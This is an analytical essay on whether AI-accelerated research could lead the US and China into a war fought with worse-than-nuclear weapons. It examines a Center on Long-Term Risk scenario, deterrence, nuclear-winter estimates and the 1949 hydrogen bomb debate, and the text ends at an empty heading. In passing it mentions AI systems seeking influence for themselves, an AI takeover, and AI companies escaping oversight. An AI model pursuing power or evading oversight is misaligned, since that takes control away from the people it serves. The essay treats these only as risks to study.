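# How plausible is an AI-accelerated great-power war fought with weapons worse than nuclear ones?

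## The scenario and the ideas needed to judge it

In an AI-accelerated great-power war, artificial intelligence speeds up weapons research until rival states can build weapons more destructive than today's nuclear arsenals, and the rivals then go to war and use them. A great-power war is open war between two or more of the world's strongest states, mainly the United States, China and Russia today. The best-known detailed version is the "60-Second War", an imagined clash between the United States and China in a collection of AI misuse scenarios from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. The scenario's author rated its plausibility 4 out of 10.

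The scenario has four steps. First, AI takes over most of the work of designing, testing and improving technology, including weapons (research automation). Such AI would probably also be transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the pace of research on the scale of the industrial revolution. Second, at least one government uses it to develop a weapon worse than nuclear ones. Third, rival powers go to war. This step needs its own explanation because fighting does so much damage that both sides would usually prefer a settlement, which is the starting point of the bargaining theory of war. Fourth, someone uses the weapon. Each step can happen without the next. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union both built hydrogen bombs but never used them against each other.

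A worse-than-nuclear weapon is one whose full use would kill more people, or leave survivors less able to recover, than an all-out war with today's nuclear arsenals. The comparison is between whole arsenals, so a weapon can qualify even if a single use does less damage than a single warhead. It is also a doomsday weapon if its full use would destroy or gravely endanger the state that used it. A sufficiently lethal disease that spreads freely from person to person would be a doomsday weapon, because infection does not stop at the border of the country that released it.

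### A peacetime arms race or a wartime crash programme

The steps can come in two orders. In the first, the rivals arm against each other during years of peace, so the new weapons are ready when war begins. The 60-Second War follows this order. In the second, war begins with the weapons both sides already have, and a government that fears defeat uses its automated laboratories to develop something worse.

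Both versions have to fit inside the research window, the time between research automation and whatever ends the rivalry or takes the decision out of human hands. The window could close through a settlement, one side's lasting victory, or AI systems that no government controls any longer. A peacetime arms race may have the whole window, but a crash programme has only as long as the war lasts. A great power desperate enough to want a worse-than-nuclear weapon also already has nuclear weapons it could use instead. The wartime version therefore needs a war fierce enough to justify the programme but restrained enough that nobody uses nuclear weapons before the new weapon is ready. Very fast research is the only thing that would obviously ease that problem.

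The motive is more plausible in the wartime version. Governments at war accept losses and dangers that they would refuse in peace, and a leader who expects to lose everything has less reason to worry about a weapon's side effects. It is harder to explain why a state at peace that can already devastate its rival would pay for a weapon that might also kill its own people. Its reasons would depend heavily on how safe it thinks its existing deterrent is.

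### Deterrence and second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. In the 1961 budget message, President Kennedy said a potential attacker must see that "sufficient retaliatory forces will be able to survive a first strike", get through the attacker's defences and inflict unacceptable losses. The U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quoted this as one of the most authoritative statements of American policy.

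A second strike is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The hard part is making sure that enough weapons survive, which even a large arsenal doesn't guarantee. Suppose one state keeps 1,000 missiles in silos that its enemy has mapped, and another keeps 100 on submarines that nobody can find. An enemy able to hit every fixed target in the first hour has more to fear from the 100 on submarines. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter stressed this distinction in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, soon after the Sputnik launches, when others wanted to respond to the Soviet Union with more or better bombers and rockets. He argued that matching the enemy's ability to strike first misses the point, because deterrence takes "a capability to strike second".

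When both rivals have that capability, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes this as a limit on great-power conflict since the late 1950s. Each side is nearly certain that a large nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation, so neither launches one. Military planners have nonetheless kept studying first strikes that would cripple the other side's nuclear forces before they can be launched.

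A secure second strike weakens the case for building weapons worse than nuclear ones, because a state that can already inflict unacceptable losses gains little deterrence by threatening greater ones. It also discourages the use of such weapons, because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear ones. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours that AI can give no state more than a limited form of dominance as long as nuclear-armed states keep a secure second strike. A government that expected AI to take away its ability to retaliate might look for a substitute that no first strike could remove, such as a doomsday weapon.

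Missile submarines are the usual test of whether AI could do that, since most analysts treat them as the most secure part of a nuclear force. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez reviewed quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI-assisted processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, brings a real but incremental improvement in detection. Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are hard to find today. Pimpale worries about a large AI lead rather than the near-term technology that Sanchez examined, so they can both be right. But a large lead is what the rivals in the scenario fear, so Sanchez's finding is much less reassuring about a world of automated research than about the next few years.

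### How bad an all-out nuclear war would be

The benchmark for "worse than nuclear" is a war fought with today's nuclear arsenals. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2026) estimates that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and Russia and the United States owned around 83 per cent of those.

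In one modelled nuclear war, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each strike the United States, Russia, China and four other countries. The direct effects kill about 360 million people, and famine kills far more. Burning cities send soort into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, where it blocks sunlight and cools the surface for years. With 150 million tonnes of soot aloft, the calories from the world's main crops fall by around 90 per cent three to four years after the war. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the research, reports the resulting estimates of more than 5 billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States and more than 2 billion from one between India and Pakistan. The larger figure is about three quarters of the 6.7 billion people in the model and depends on the assumption that international trade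 in food stops.

A rival team expects fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder results, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also note. The disagreement is hard to settle because the calculation has many steps, from the choice of targets through fire, smoke, climate and crops to the behaviour of hungry people. A committee requested by the US Congress concluded in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) that uncertainty grows with every step. The committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It did give a reason to doubt the highest estimates. Its scenario for a large war between major powers uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 above, and it thinks states would be more likely to fire about half of their arsenals than all of them.

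Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists' views differ by employer. Those at universities and civilian federal laboratories mostly predict severe cooling, while those at Livermore and Los Alamos, which design American nuclear weapons, mostly doubt it. Ross suspects that institutional interest influences the weapons laboratories, though he grants that the uncertainties are real and that criticism of the civilian work is often fair. An employer's interest is a reason to check a result, but it doesn't settle how much soot a modern city would produce, which remains an open physical question.

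Most people who have studied the question do not think such a war could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even firing all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads would most likely not cause extinction, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also find direct extinction unlikely, but add that a nuclear war would leave humanity much less able to cope with other threats. When the blog Overcoming Bias asked the climate modeller Luke Oman for an estimate, he put the chance of extinction from the 150-million-tonne case at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

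Oman's number is less precise than it looks. It relies on a comparison with the eruption of the Toba supervolcano, which humans survived some 70,000 years ago, and on the Southern Hemisphere escaping the worst of the cold. Oman thought there was perhaps a 1 to 5 per cent chance that the south would fare worse than it did after Toba, and said the whole estimate could be well off. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* treats the question as debatable and impossible to answer without fighting the war. Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair of a United Nations panel on the subject, told reporters that the panel hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. He was speaking at the panel's first meeting, so he was describing an aim rather than a finding. The panel's report is due in 2027, according to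 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

So the benchmark runs from a few hundred million deaths to more than 5 billion. If the true figure is near the low end, a new weapon would not need to be very exotic to exceed it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins estimate that the 1918 influenza killed 1 to 5 per cent of humanity, which today would mean roughly 80 to 400 million people. If the true figure is near the high end, a weapon could be worse only by killing most of the species or by making recovery much harder.

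Ross explains that researchers who accept the high estimates also speak of "self-assured destruction", because the smoke from even a successful first strike would starve the attacker's own people. If they are right, states with large nuclear arsenals already hold weapons whose use would ruin them, which is the defining property of a doomsday weapon. These states have kept and modernised their arsenals in the four decades since scientists first warned of nuclear winter. The precedent is imperfect, because governments built the bombs before anyone had heard of nuclear winter, and many of their advisers still doubt it.

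### What "irrational" can mean

Here, a state's decision to build a weapon is irrational if building it does not serve the state's interests. The 60-Second War makes such a decision a condition of its story and puts the word "irrational" in quotation marks. That caution is sensible, because people use the word for at least four kinds of decision, some much more common than others.

A government can reason soundly and still act on a false belief. For example, a president might order a doomsday weapon because the intelligence service wrongly reports that the enemy has one. The scenario's author similarly suggests that leaders might build such weapons because they mistakenly believe nuclear deterrence is no longer enough. Matt Korda, a nuclear analyst at SIPRI, warns that in nuclear-armed states drifting towards authoritarianism, one can no longer assume that leaders will get accurate data in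 a crisis or act rationally.

A decision can also serve a leader or an organisation at the state's expense. For example, a weapons laboratory facing closure could secure its budget for ten years by persuading an ageing ruler that the nation needs a superweapon. Everyone involved may be reasoning clearly, but the country pays for the weapon and bears the risk. Ross's account of the soot dispute shows a mild form of the same pressure, with experts judging a danger while their institutions stand to gain from one answer.

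Two states can each reason soundly and still both end up worse off. Each would rather neither had the weapon than both did, but both build it because each fears being the only one without it. A state might score the outcomes 4 for having the weapon alone, 3 if neither has it, 2 if both do, and 1 if only its rival does. Building then earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival abstains, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival builds. Building is better either way, so both states build and get 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, describes something close to it today, with great powers protecting their own security in ways that make everyone less secure.

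The trap depends on valuing sole possession at 4, but a weapon that would also kill its owner may be worth little. If its value is 2.5 instead, a state that trusts its rival to abstain does better by abstaining too, while a state that expects its rival to build still builds. The outcome then depends largely on whether each side can check what the other is doing, which is hard when research is secret.

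Lastly, a government may choose to look reckless to deter its enemies. It might announce a device that will poison the whole planet if anyone invades, and hope that nobody tests the threat. Strategists call this general idea the madman theory, a phrase associated with Richard Nixon. If the threat works, the decision serves the state's interests and only looked irrational. The threat has to be public, because it can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. It also has to be believable, which may require building the device. Once the device exists, an accident or miscalculation would do as much harm as if the government really were reckless.

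The scenario would be very unlikely if it required a mad ruler. But misinformation, institutional self-interest and arms races are ordinary features of defence policy, so the condition is easier to meet than the word "irrational" suggests. It is still unclear whether they are strong enough to lead a government to a weapon that could destroy it.

### Possible, plausible and probable

Something is possible if no known fact rules it out. It is plausible if people with recognisable motives and obtainable means could bring it about through steps that each follow believably from the last. Its probability is the numerical chance that it will happen. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that American policy on unconventional weapons keeps treating possible threats as plausible ones. They want analysts to stress-test the assumptions in nightmare scenarios, including those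 about AI-enabled bioweapons, especially where evidence from real incidents is thin. This is good advice, but it overlooks the fact that there can be no incidents involving a weapon that nobody has built. Moving from plausible to probable also needs care. Researchers at RAND examined ways AI could cause a major war and judged that they would probably not trigger one directly, because leaders tend to manage crises and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression.

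A plausibility rating is a judgement of how believable a scenario is under stated assumptions. A score of 4 out of 10 does not mean a 40 per cent chance, because five incompatible futures could each score 4, but their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 per cent.

The rating of the 60-Second War is also conditional. It opens with the words "If there is enough time", meaning time to automate research, production and military command. Write W for the war and T for there being enough time. The judgement concerns W given T, and if the war cannot happen without T, then

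P(W) = P(W given T) × P(T).

To use invented figures, if there is a 20 per cent chance of enough time, and a 10 per cent chance of war given enough time, the chance of war is 2 per cent. Quoting 10 per cent as the overall chance would overstate the danger fivefold.

Detailed stories also lead people to commit what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be likelier than one of them alone. That can't be right, since every case of "A and B" is also a case of A. In an experiment in the early 1980s, they asked professional forecasters about the coming year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group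 gave the higher figure, even though its event was narrower. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

Each detail in the scenario, including war over Taiwan, a race for advanced AI, drone swarms and engineered disease, makes the story easier to picture but less probable. The scenario's author described the collection's war scenarios as "conjunctive", meaning that several things must all happen. The broader claim that great powers will fight with worse-than-nuclear weapons covers the 60-Second War and every other route to the same end, so it must be at least as probable as any single story about it. Proving that China would never invade Taiwan for its chip factories would refute one of those stories, but not the broader claim.

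## The 60-Second War scenario and its plausibility rating

*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Samuel Martin, 2024) presents the 60-Second War as one of thirteen scenarios in which people use transformative AI in ways that could end civilisation or permanently stunt it. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists the report under 6 November 2024, but the suggested citation gives 14 October. Much of the evidence is older, such as Replicator, a drone programme the Pentagon unveiled in August 2023, which the report cites as a sign of military automation. Martin calls a weapon "near-term" if it is within five years away, so the five years probably start in 2023 or 2024.

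### The world the story assumes

All thirteen stories share a baseline set ten to twenty years from now. By then AI is used in nearly every part of the economy, and factories in rich countries run almost without people. Regulation lags behind. The leading military powers have vast arsenals of autonomous weapons, and most people expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a decade or even a few years.

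Martin assumes that AI improves gradually, over years, so human organisations still make the important decisions while it becomes dangerous. Martin also assumes that AI obeys its owners well enough that misuse is a bigger worry than disobedience. The research window depends on both assumptions. If AI leapt to superintelligence in a few months, nobody would have time to build the automated factories, and if it stopped obeying, the war would no longer be a human decision.

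The story also needs American and Chinese leaders to expect a decisive leap rather than gradual progress. They believe that a lead of a few months in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, would bring absolute dominance. Martin leaves open whether they are right. If they are, one side may win the race, or lose control of its AI, before the new weapons exist. If they are wrong, the story needs them to keep believing this after many years in which no lead has proved decisive.

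The mistaken version is believable because serious people already hold the belief. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects AI to bring a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Years without a decisive lead might not calm anyone either. The baseline describes a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from such a period, when governments can easily misjudge each other.

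### From Taiwan to a war that nobody can stop

The story opens with the United States and China competing over Taiwan and racing to build AGI. The two contests are connected because Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a tabletop exercise with much the same trigger. The team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion. The exercise suggests that Martin's opening is not far-fetched, though it can't show what real governments would do.

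Both countries then increasingly automate their economies and remove the rules that slowed weapons research. New weapons enter mass production almost as quickly as AI can design them, and each country hurries to counter the other's. Most of the new technology favours the attacker, so neither country can be sure it could retaliate after being attacked. At the height of the race, each unveils a doomsday weapon "intended as an ultimate deterrent". Martin suggests this could be an engineered disease or nanoscale machines that build copies of themselves.

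The deterrent doesn't work. China invades Taiwan, perhaps to seize the chip maker TSMC and get ahead in AGI. The United States defends the island, and Chinese and American forces attack each other directly. Both governments have handed so many decisions to AI that they can neither recall their forces nor follow what is happening, and each misreads the other. After conventional attacks have done enough damage to civilian targets, one side attacks the enemy's population. The war ends with ruined cities, a damaged biosphere and scattered bands of survivors looking for food.

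The 60 seconds in the title must refer to the escalation, since invading an island takes longer than a minute. Martin also says that China starts the war deliberately, so AI speeds up a war that people chose. But why would China attack an American partner just after the United States had unveiled a weapon that could end civilisation?

The most likely answer is what strategists call the stability–instability paradox, in which each side may feel safe starting a smaller war because total war would be suicidal for both. China's leaders might think the United States would never destroy the world over Taiwan. But American planners could have reasoned the same way before they built the weapon, and concluded that it would not protect the island.

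The loss of human control is also less inevitable than the scenario suggests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) agrees that a race would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and might tempt governments to let AI decide on nuclear launches. Several states have given assurances against this, but weaker states that are losing ground might still find it attractive, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. The paper also says that delegation could make decisions more rational. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024), a short summary of the report, similarly says that automated command might reduce the danger in some cases by making decisions more precise and considered. The war would become unstoppable only if both governments fielded systems without a working way to halt them. Martin writes elsewhere in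 the report that political and military leaders would probably insist on keeping a way to do so.

### What 4 out of 10 means

Martin scored every story from 1 to 10 for plausibility and for severity:

| Scenario | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Metrics | Unreliable AI spreads through daily life and government | 7 | 2 |
| Monolithic Monopoly | One reckless AI company escapes all oversight | 6 | 3 |
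| Let Them Eat Cake | Automation leaves most people without work or power | 6 | 4 |
| 21st Century Visigoths | Small groups get hold of weapons of mass destruction | 5 | 8 |
| Catalytic Conflict | A false alarm leads to nuclear war between NATO and Russia | 5 | 7 |
| **The 60-Second War** | **The United States and China fight with worse-than-nuclear weapons** | **4** | **9** |
| Cascading Collapse | A cyberattack brings down an automated economy | 4 | 4 |
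| Silent Strings | An alliance spreads a totalitarian ideology worldwide | 3 | 5 |
| Heaven on Earth | Addictive virtual worlds hollow out society | 3 | 4 |
| Freedom in Security | Democracies slide into permanent surveillance | 3 | 4 |
| Authoritarian Pivotal Act | An AI company seizes world power | 3 | 4 |
| Hell on Earth | Ideologies that glorify suffering take over | 2 | 8 |
| 2084 | A totalitarian China conquers the world | 2 | 6 |

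The 60-Second War ranks in the middle for plausibility, with five stories scoring higher, six lower and one the same. It has the highest severity score. Martin warns that the scores rest on "initial intuition and judgement" rather than rigorous evidence, and says they are meant to help decide which scenarios deserve more research.

The plausibility scores are ordinal, so they rank the stories but don't measure how much more plausible one is than another. They also don't account for the chance that the baseline is wrong. Martin would give about 4 out of 10 to a takeover by AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a takeover would close the research window and so could prevent the 60-Second War, which has a similar score.

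The report isn't entirely consistent about what the plausibility score measures. According to an early passage, it expresses how likely a scenario is to happen, but according to the appendix, the scores only rank the scenarios against each other. The appendix is safer to rely on because it deals with the scale directly.

The severity rating of 9 has a different problem, which is that Martin decided in advance how destructive the weapons would be. A 10 means certain existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its long-term potential, and Martin justifies the 9 by saying that the war is "by specification" far worse than a nuclear one. The 9 therefore describes the scenario and isn't evidence that anyone could build such weapons, or that a real war fought with them would go so badly.

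### The survey behind the report

The report grew out of a survey of researchers. Martin dates the survey to 2019, but Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, say they ran it in August 2020. They contacted 135 people at leading AI safety and governance organisations and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then divide the probability among five named scenarios and "other".

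War was one of the five scenarios. Each named scenario received a median between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and "other" received 20 per cent. Individual answers varied much more, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70 per cent or more. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. When a reader later tried to derive research priorities from the figures, Clarke advised against it, partly because the scenarios overlap.

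The figure for war is conditional on an AI catastrophe having happened. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that respondents put the chance of any AI catastrophe at a median of about 10 per cent. A tenth of that would be 1 per cent for war, though multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate. The survey's war option was also far broader than the 60-Second War, because it covered any human war in which AI made the difference, including one fought with existing nuclear weapons.

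The survey mainly showed Martin a gap to fill. The medians for war, misuse and "other" added up to about 40 per cent, yet few people had described in detail how any of these might happen. The thirteen stories were an attempt to do so. Martin then scored them using personal judgement.

### The same danger without new weapons

*Catalytic Conflict*, the other war story, requires no weapons worse than today's nuclear ones. Russia acquires AI-driven drone swarms and automated monitoring systems, which unsettle NATO. The monitoring system mistakes a Russian exercise near the border for a real swarm attack. NATO's leaders think they have no time to check, and strike first. Russia's outmatched army retreats and uses tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Each side then fears that more accurate missiles will soon destroy its arsenal, and both fire everything they have. Martin never explains how a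 Russian system's mistake would alarm NATO.

The 60-Second War scenario scores 5 for plausibility and 7 for severity. Human judgement averted several close calls during the Cold War, and faster weapons would leave less time for it, which makes the scenario more plausible. However, Martin finds it hard to imagine that anyone would launch nuclear weapons without consulting heads of state.

So a story with no new weapons, and no decision to build them, scores only one point higher. That is a surprisingly small difference, given how demanding those two conditions are. But the stories also differ in who fights and in whether the war begins by accident. Isolating the effect of the new weapons would require a score for a war between the United States and China that begins over Taiwan and is fought with existing arsenals, and the report has no such story.

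Ordinary nuclear war already scores 7 out of 10 for severity, so most of the severity doesn't depend on new weapons. But a 7 is hard to reconcile with Martin's own remark that nuclear war probably doesn't threaten extinction through nuclear winter. The score seems to mix how terrible a war would be with how likely it is that humanity would never recover.

The two scores are ordinal, which means they show rank order but not how far apart the ranks are, so multiplying them doesn't give a meaningful result. The near tie between the products, 36 for the 60-Second War and 35 for Catalytic Conflict, is therefore meaningless too.

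### Weapons with little strategic use

Martin's main doubt about the 60-Second War is whether either side would have a motive for it. A disease that spreads freely is "tactically useless", because it would threaten the winner's population too and bring nobody closer to holding Taiwan. The report finds no explicit Chinese aim of exterminating populations or waging total war, and it argues that both countries have strong reasons to avoid weapons that the whole world condemns. If either did use one, Martin would expect limited use, like Ukraine's use of cluster munitions, though that comparison fits a contagious disease poorly.

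On the other hand, states have built weapons of doubtful value before. Martin cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which lasted for decades. Cost would also matter less than it does now, because two hugely enlarged, automated economies could easily pay for weapons nobody else could afford.

The Soviet precedent shows that a great power can spend heavily on such weapons, but not that it would use them in a great-power war, since the Soviet Union never did. The Soviet Union also kept its programme secret, whereas the rivals in the 60-Second War announce their weapons to deter each other. Martin accepts that the most contentious part of the story is that both sides develop and use "strategically senseless" weapons.

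Martin offers two circumstances that would make their use more likely. One is a China that has become more totalitarian and is decaying from within, as in *2084*, but that story scores only 2 out of 10. The other is a war over Taiwan in which AI has made a devastating first strike the only way to win. Such a war would give a reason to strike first, but hardly a reason to strike with a disease, because people take days to fall ill and the enemy can launch its missiles in the meantime.

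Fear of losing the ability to launch a second strike would be a better motive for building a doomsday weapon, so the case for such a weapon depends heavily on whether AI would undermine that ability.

### Could AI remove the second strike?

The report mostly assumes this point instead of arguing for it. Martin calls it "not unreasonable" to think that some new technologies will favour the attacker, but concedes that the complete erosion of mutual assured destruction "needs more justification". The report's review of individual technologies also gives reasons to doubt the attacker's advantage, since lasers and other defences may stop drone swarms and cyberdefence could eventually win out over attack.

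*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supplies some of the missing argument. It raises the possibility that autonomous weapons could disable command systems and nuclear forces before anyone could order retaliation, and that AI could locate missiles and submarines, making a first strike less risky. Sanchez's finding that submarine detection is improving only incrementally is a reason for caution about the submarine claim, at least for the next few years.

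The speed of change may matter more than any single invention. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new Columbia-class submarines. Construction of the first formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. If every year AI can find a new way to defeat submarines, a navy that needs eleven years to build one can't keep up. AI might help the navy find weaknesses in its own forces first, but according to the paper, it is doubtful that modifying existing systems could fix them.

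In the 60-Second War, both governments fear the enemy's missile defences as well as its first strike, so technology has to help attackers find hidden weapons and help defenders stop incoming ones. "Favouring the attacker" is therefore too simple a description. To escape retaliation, a country would have to destroy most of its enemy's weapons and then intercept the missiles that survived. If missiles always got through, attackers would be favoured in the ordinary sense, but retaliation would be more certain.

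The scenario requires only that each side fear the other has achieved this. But the same fear could start a war too early for the scenario. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if superintelligence might break deterrence, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project to build it as an existential threat. The rival might attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. If deterrence would survive superintelligence, however, the project would bring no decisive military advantage, and neither side would have much need for a doomsday weapon.

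The 60-Second War requires a situation between these cases, in which both governments are worried enough to build a substitute for their nuclear forces but not so worried that they attack before it is ready. This could happen if confidence in the second strike fell slowly and neither side could tell how far it had fallen. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns more broadly that destabilising AI developments could upset the balance of power and make great-power conflict more likely. AI could do this without any new weapon of mass destruction.

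A war over Taiwan could also come before the technology, for unrelated reasons. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasters rarely allow for this. In one detailed scenario it discusses, China blockades Taiwan only in 2034, and only in response to American cyberattacks on China's AI programme. An earlier war could lead to weapons worse than nuclear ones only through a wartime crash programme, which would be a different scenario from Martin's.

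### Five steps and eight technologies

Martin breaks the path to catastrophe into five steps. AI becomes capable of contributing to a weapon (C). Someone has the intent and the practical means to build and deploy it (B). A war starts (W). The war escalates to extreme levels (E). The escalated war then ends civilisation (X). The probability of the whole chain is

P(C) × P(B given C) × P(W given C, B) × P(E given C, B, W) × P(X given C, B, W, E).

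If each step had a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have a probability of about 3 per cent. These figures are invented, and the real steps affect one another. For example, fear of a rival's AI could make a government more willing both to build a weapon and to go to war. The chain also places building before war, so it describes a peacetime arms race and leaves out a wartime crash programme.

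A technology can be dangerous at one step and harmless at another. Martin points out that making nuclear weapons a thousand times more powerful might do little to raise tensions, yet would make a war that began for other reasons far more dangerous. Automated command, by contrast, might start or escalate a war without making any weapon more destructive.

The report then puts nine questions to each of eight military technologies. They include how soon AI could do the intellectual work, whether progress depends on hardware, whether treaties or countermeasures would help, and whether use would be more destructive than a nuclear war. The answers to the last question narrow the field considerably:

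| Technology | When it matters | More destructive than a nuclear war? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Within 5 years | Potentially yes |
| Cyberattacks | Within 5 years | No, unless the world is very heavily automated |
| Faster weapons research | After 5 years | Probably not by itself |
| Autonomous drones | After 5 years | Possible but unlikely |
| Automated strategic command | After 5 years | Probably not |
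| Advanced nuclear weapons | 10 to 30 years | Plausibly, if total destructive power grows |
| Nanoweapons | 10 to 30 years | Yes, plausibly far more |
| Orbital and other exotic weapons | 10 to 30 years | Yes, plausibly far more |

Martin ranks biological weapons and cyberattacks first because they depend mostly on software. Drones and automated factories have to wait for robotics and military procurement, and the last three technologies need difficult hardware or new science. Faster research is on the list because speed itself can be destabilising. A drone swarm that went from concept to the start of mass production in one year, instead of the usual fifteen, could upset a military balance before the other side had time to respond.

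Four of the eight could be worse than nuclear war, and three of those four may be up to thirty years away. The scenario's baseline is only ten to twenty years ahead, so those three could easily arrive too late for it. Faster progress in robotics might bring some of them forward, but it could also speed up the development of defences against them. The report acknowledges that faster research might favour defence overall if governments directed it that way.

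Disease is therefore the only worse-than-nuclear weapon that Martin expects to matter soon. The report cites a forecast of two to three years from the AI company Anthropic, but that forecast was about AI lowering the expertise needed to make existing biological weapons. The report describes the prospects for new and extremely destructive ones as unknown, and a shortage of good biological data could delay them until the long term.

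Making a disease useful as a weapon also conflicts with making it catastrophic. Martin expects targeted biological weapons to be harder to develop, and thinks they would make escalation more likely but pose less danger to the species. The 60-Second War calls its weapons "targeted", which helps to explain why a government might want them, but gives them the effects of a disease that nobody can contain. A weapon selective enough to spare its owner would be easier to justify building, but a war fought with it would not deserve the scenario's 9 for severity.

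## The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb

Martin's main doubt about the 60-Second War is whether a government would choose to build a weapon so destructive that it had little strategic use. American leaders faced a similar choice in the winter of 1949–50 over whether to pursue a bomb hundreds of times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. Many of their letters and memoranda are now public, so we can see who opposed the bomb, who wanted it and which argument settled the matter.

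The Soviet Union set off the debate by testing its first atomic bomb in late August 1949. An American aircraft picked up the debris, and President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September at the urging of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos had based its plans on the assumption that the Soviets would not test a bomb until 1952.

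Until then the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", had been a sideline. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the decision, reports that three senior physicists spent a combined total of about eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949. On 23 August 1949 the physicist Edward Teller, its most persistent advocate, put the Super last on a list of topics for a meeting at Los Alamos. Six weeks later Lewis Strauss wanted an effort as large as the wartime one that had produced the atomic bomb. Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme.

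### The scientists who said no

The commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Eight of them met in Washington at the end of October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It also thought that if the weapon worked at all, only the difficulty of carrying it to a target would limit its power. None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme.

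The Super troubled them because nobody could use it only against military targets. Its use would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. They had no general objection to nuclear weapons, and the same report recommends more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield and a study of how to produce more bomb material.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and worried that the radioactivity from even a few very large bombs could have global effects. They also argued that if the Soviet Union ever used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They hoped that by holding back, the United States could set an example that would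 put some limits on total war.

The other two, the Nobel laureates Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light", but more cautiously proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop the weapon. The pledge could work without inspectors on Soviet soil, because a country would have to test the weapon before relying on it, and others could probably detect a test from far away.

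Lee DuBridge, a member of the majority and the president of Caltech, worked out the Super's military value in December. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area. DuBridge thought thirty atomic bombs would do just as well against any realistic target. Each Super would use up resources that could otherwise make about eight atomic bombs. Allowing for other costs, it would offer a useful saving but not revolutionize warfare, since it would be two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed.

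The hope of setting an example had much weaker support. After talking to Oppenheimer, Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason for this hope. The committee could also be accused of inconsistency. It had supported slow work on the Super since 1947, and Galison and Bernstein note that it never explained why it now wanted none. Nine days before signing the majority statement, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon.

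### The case for building it

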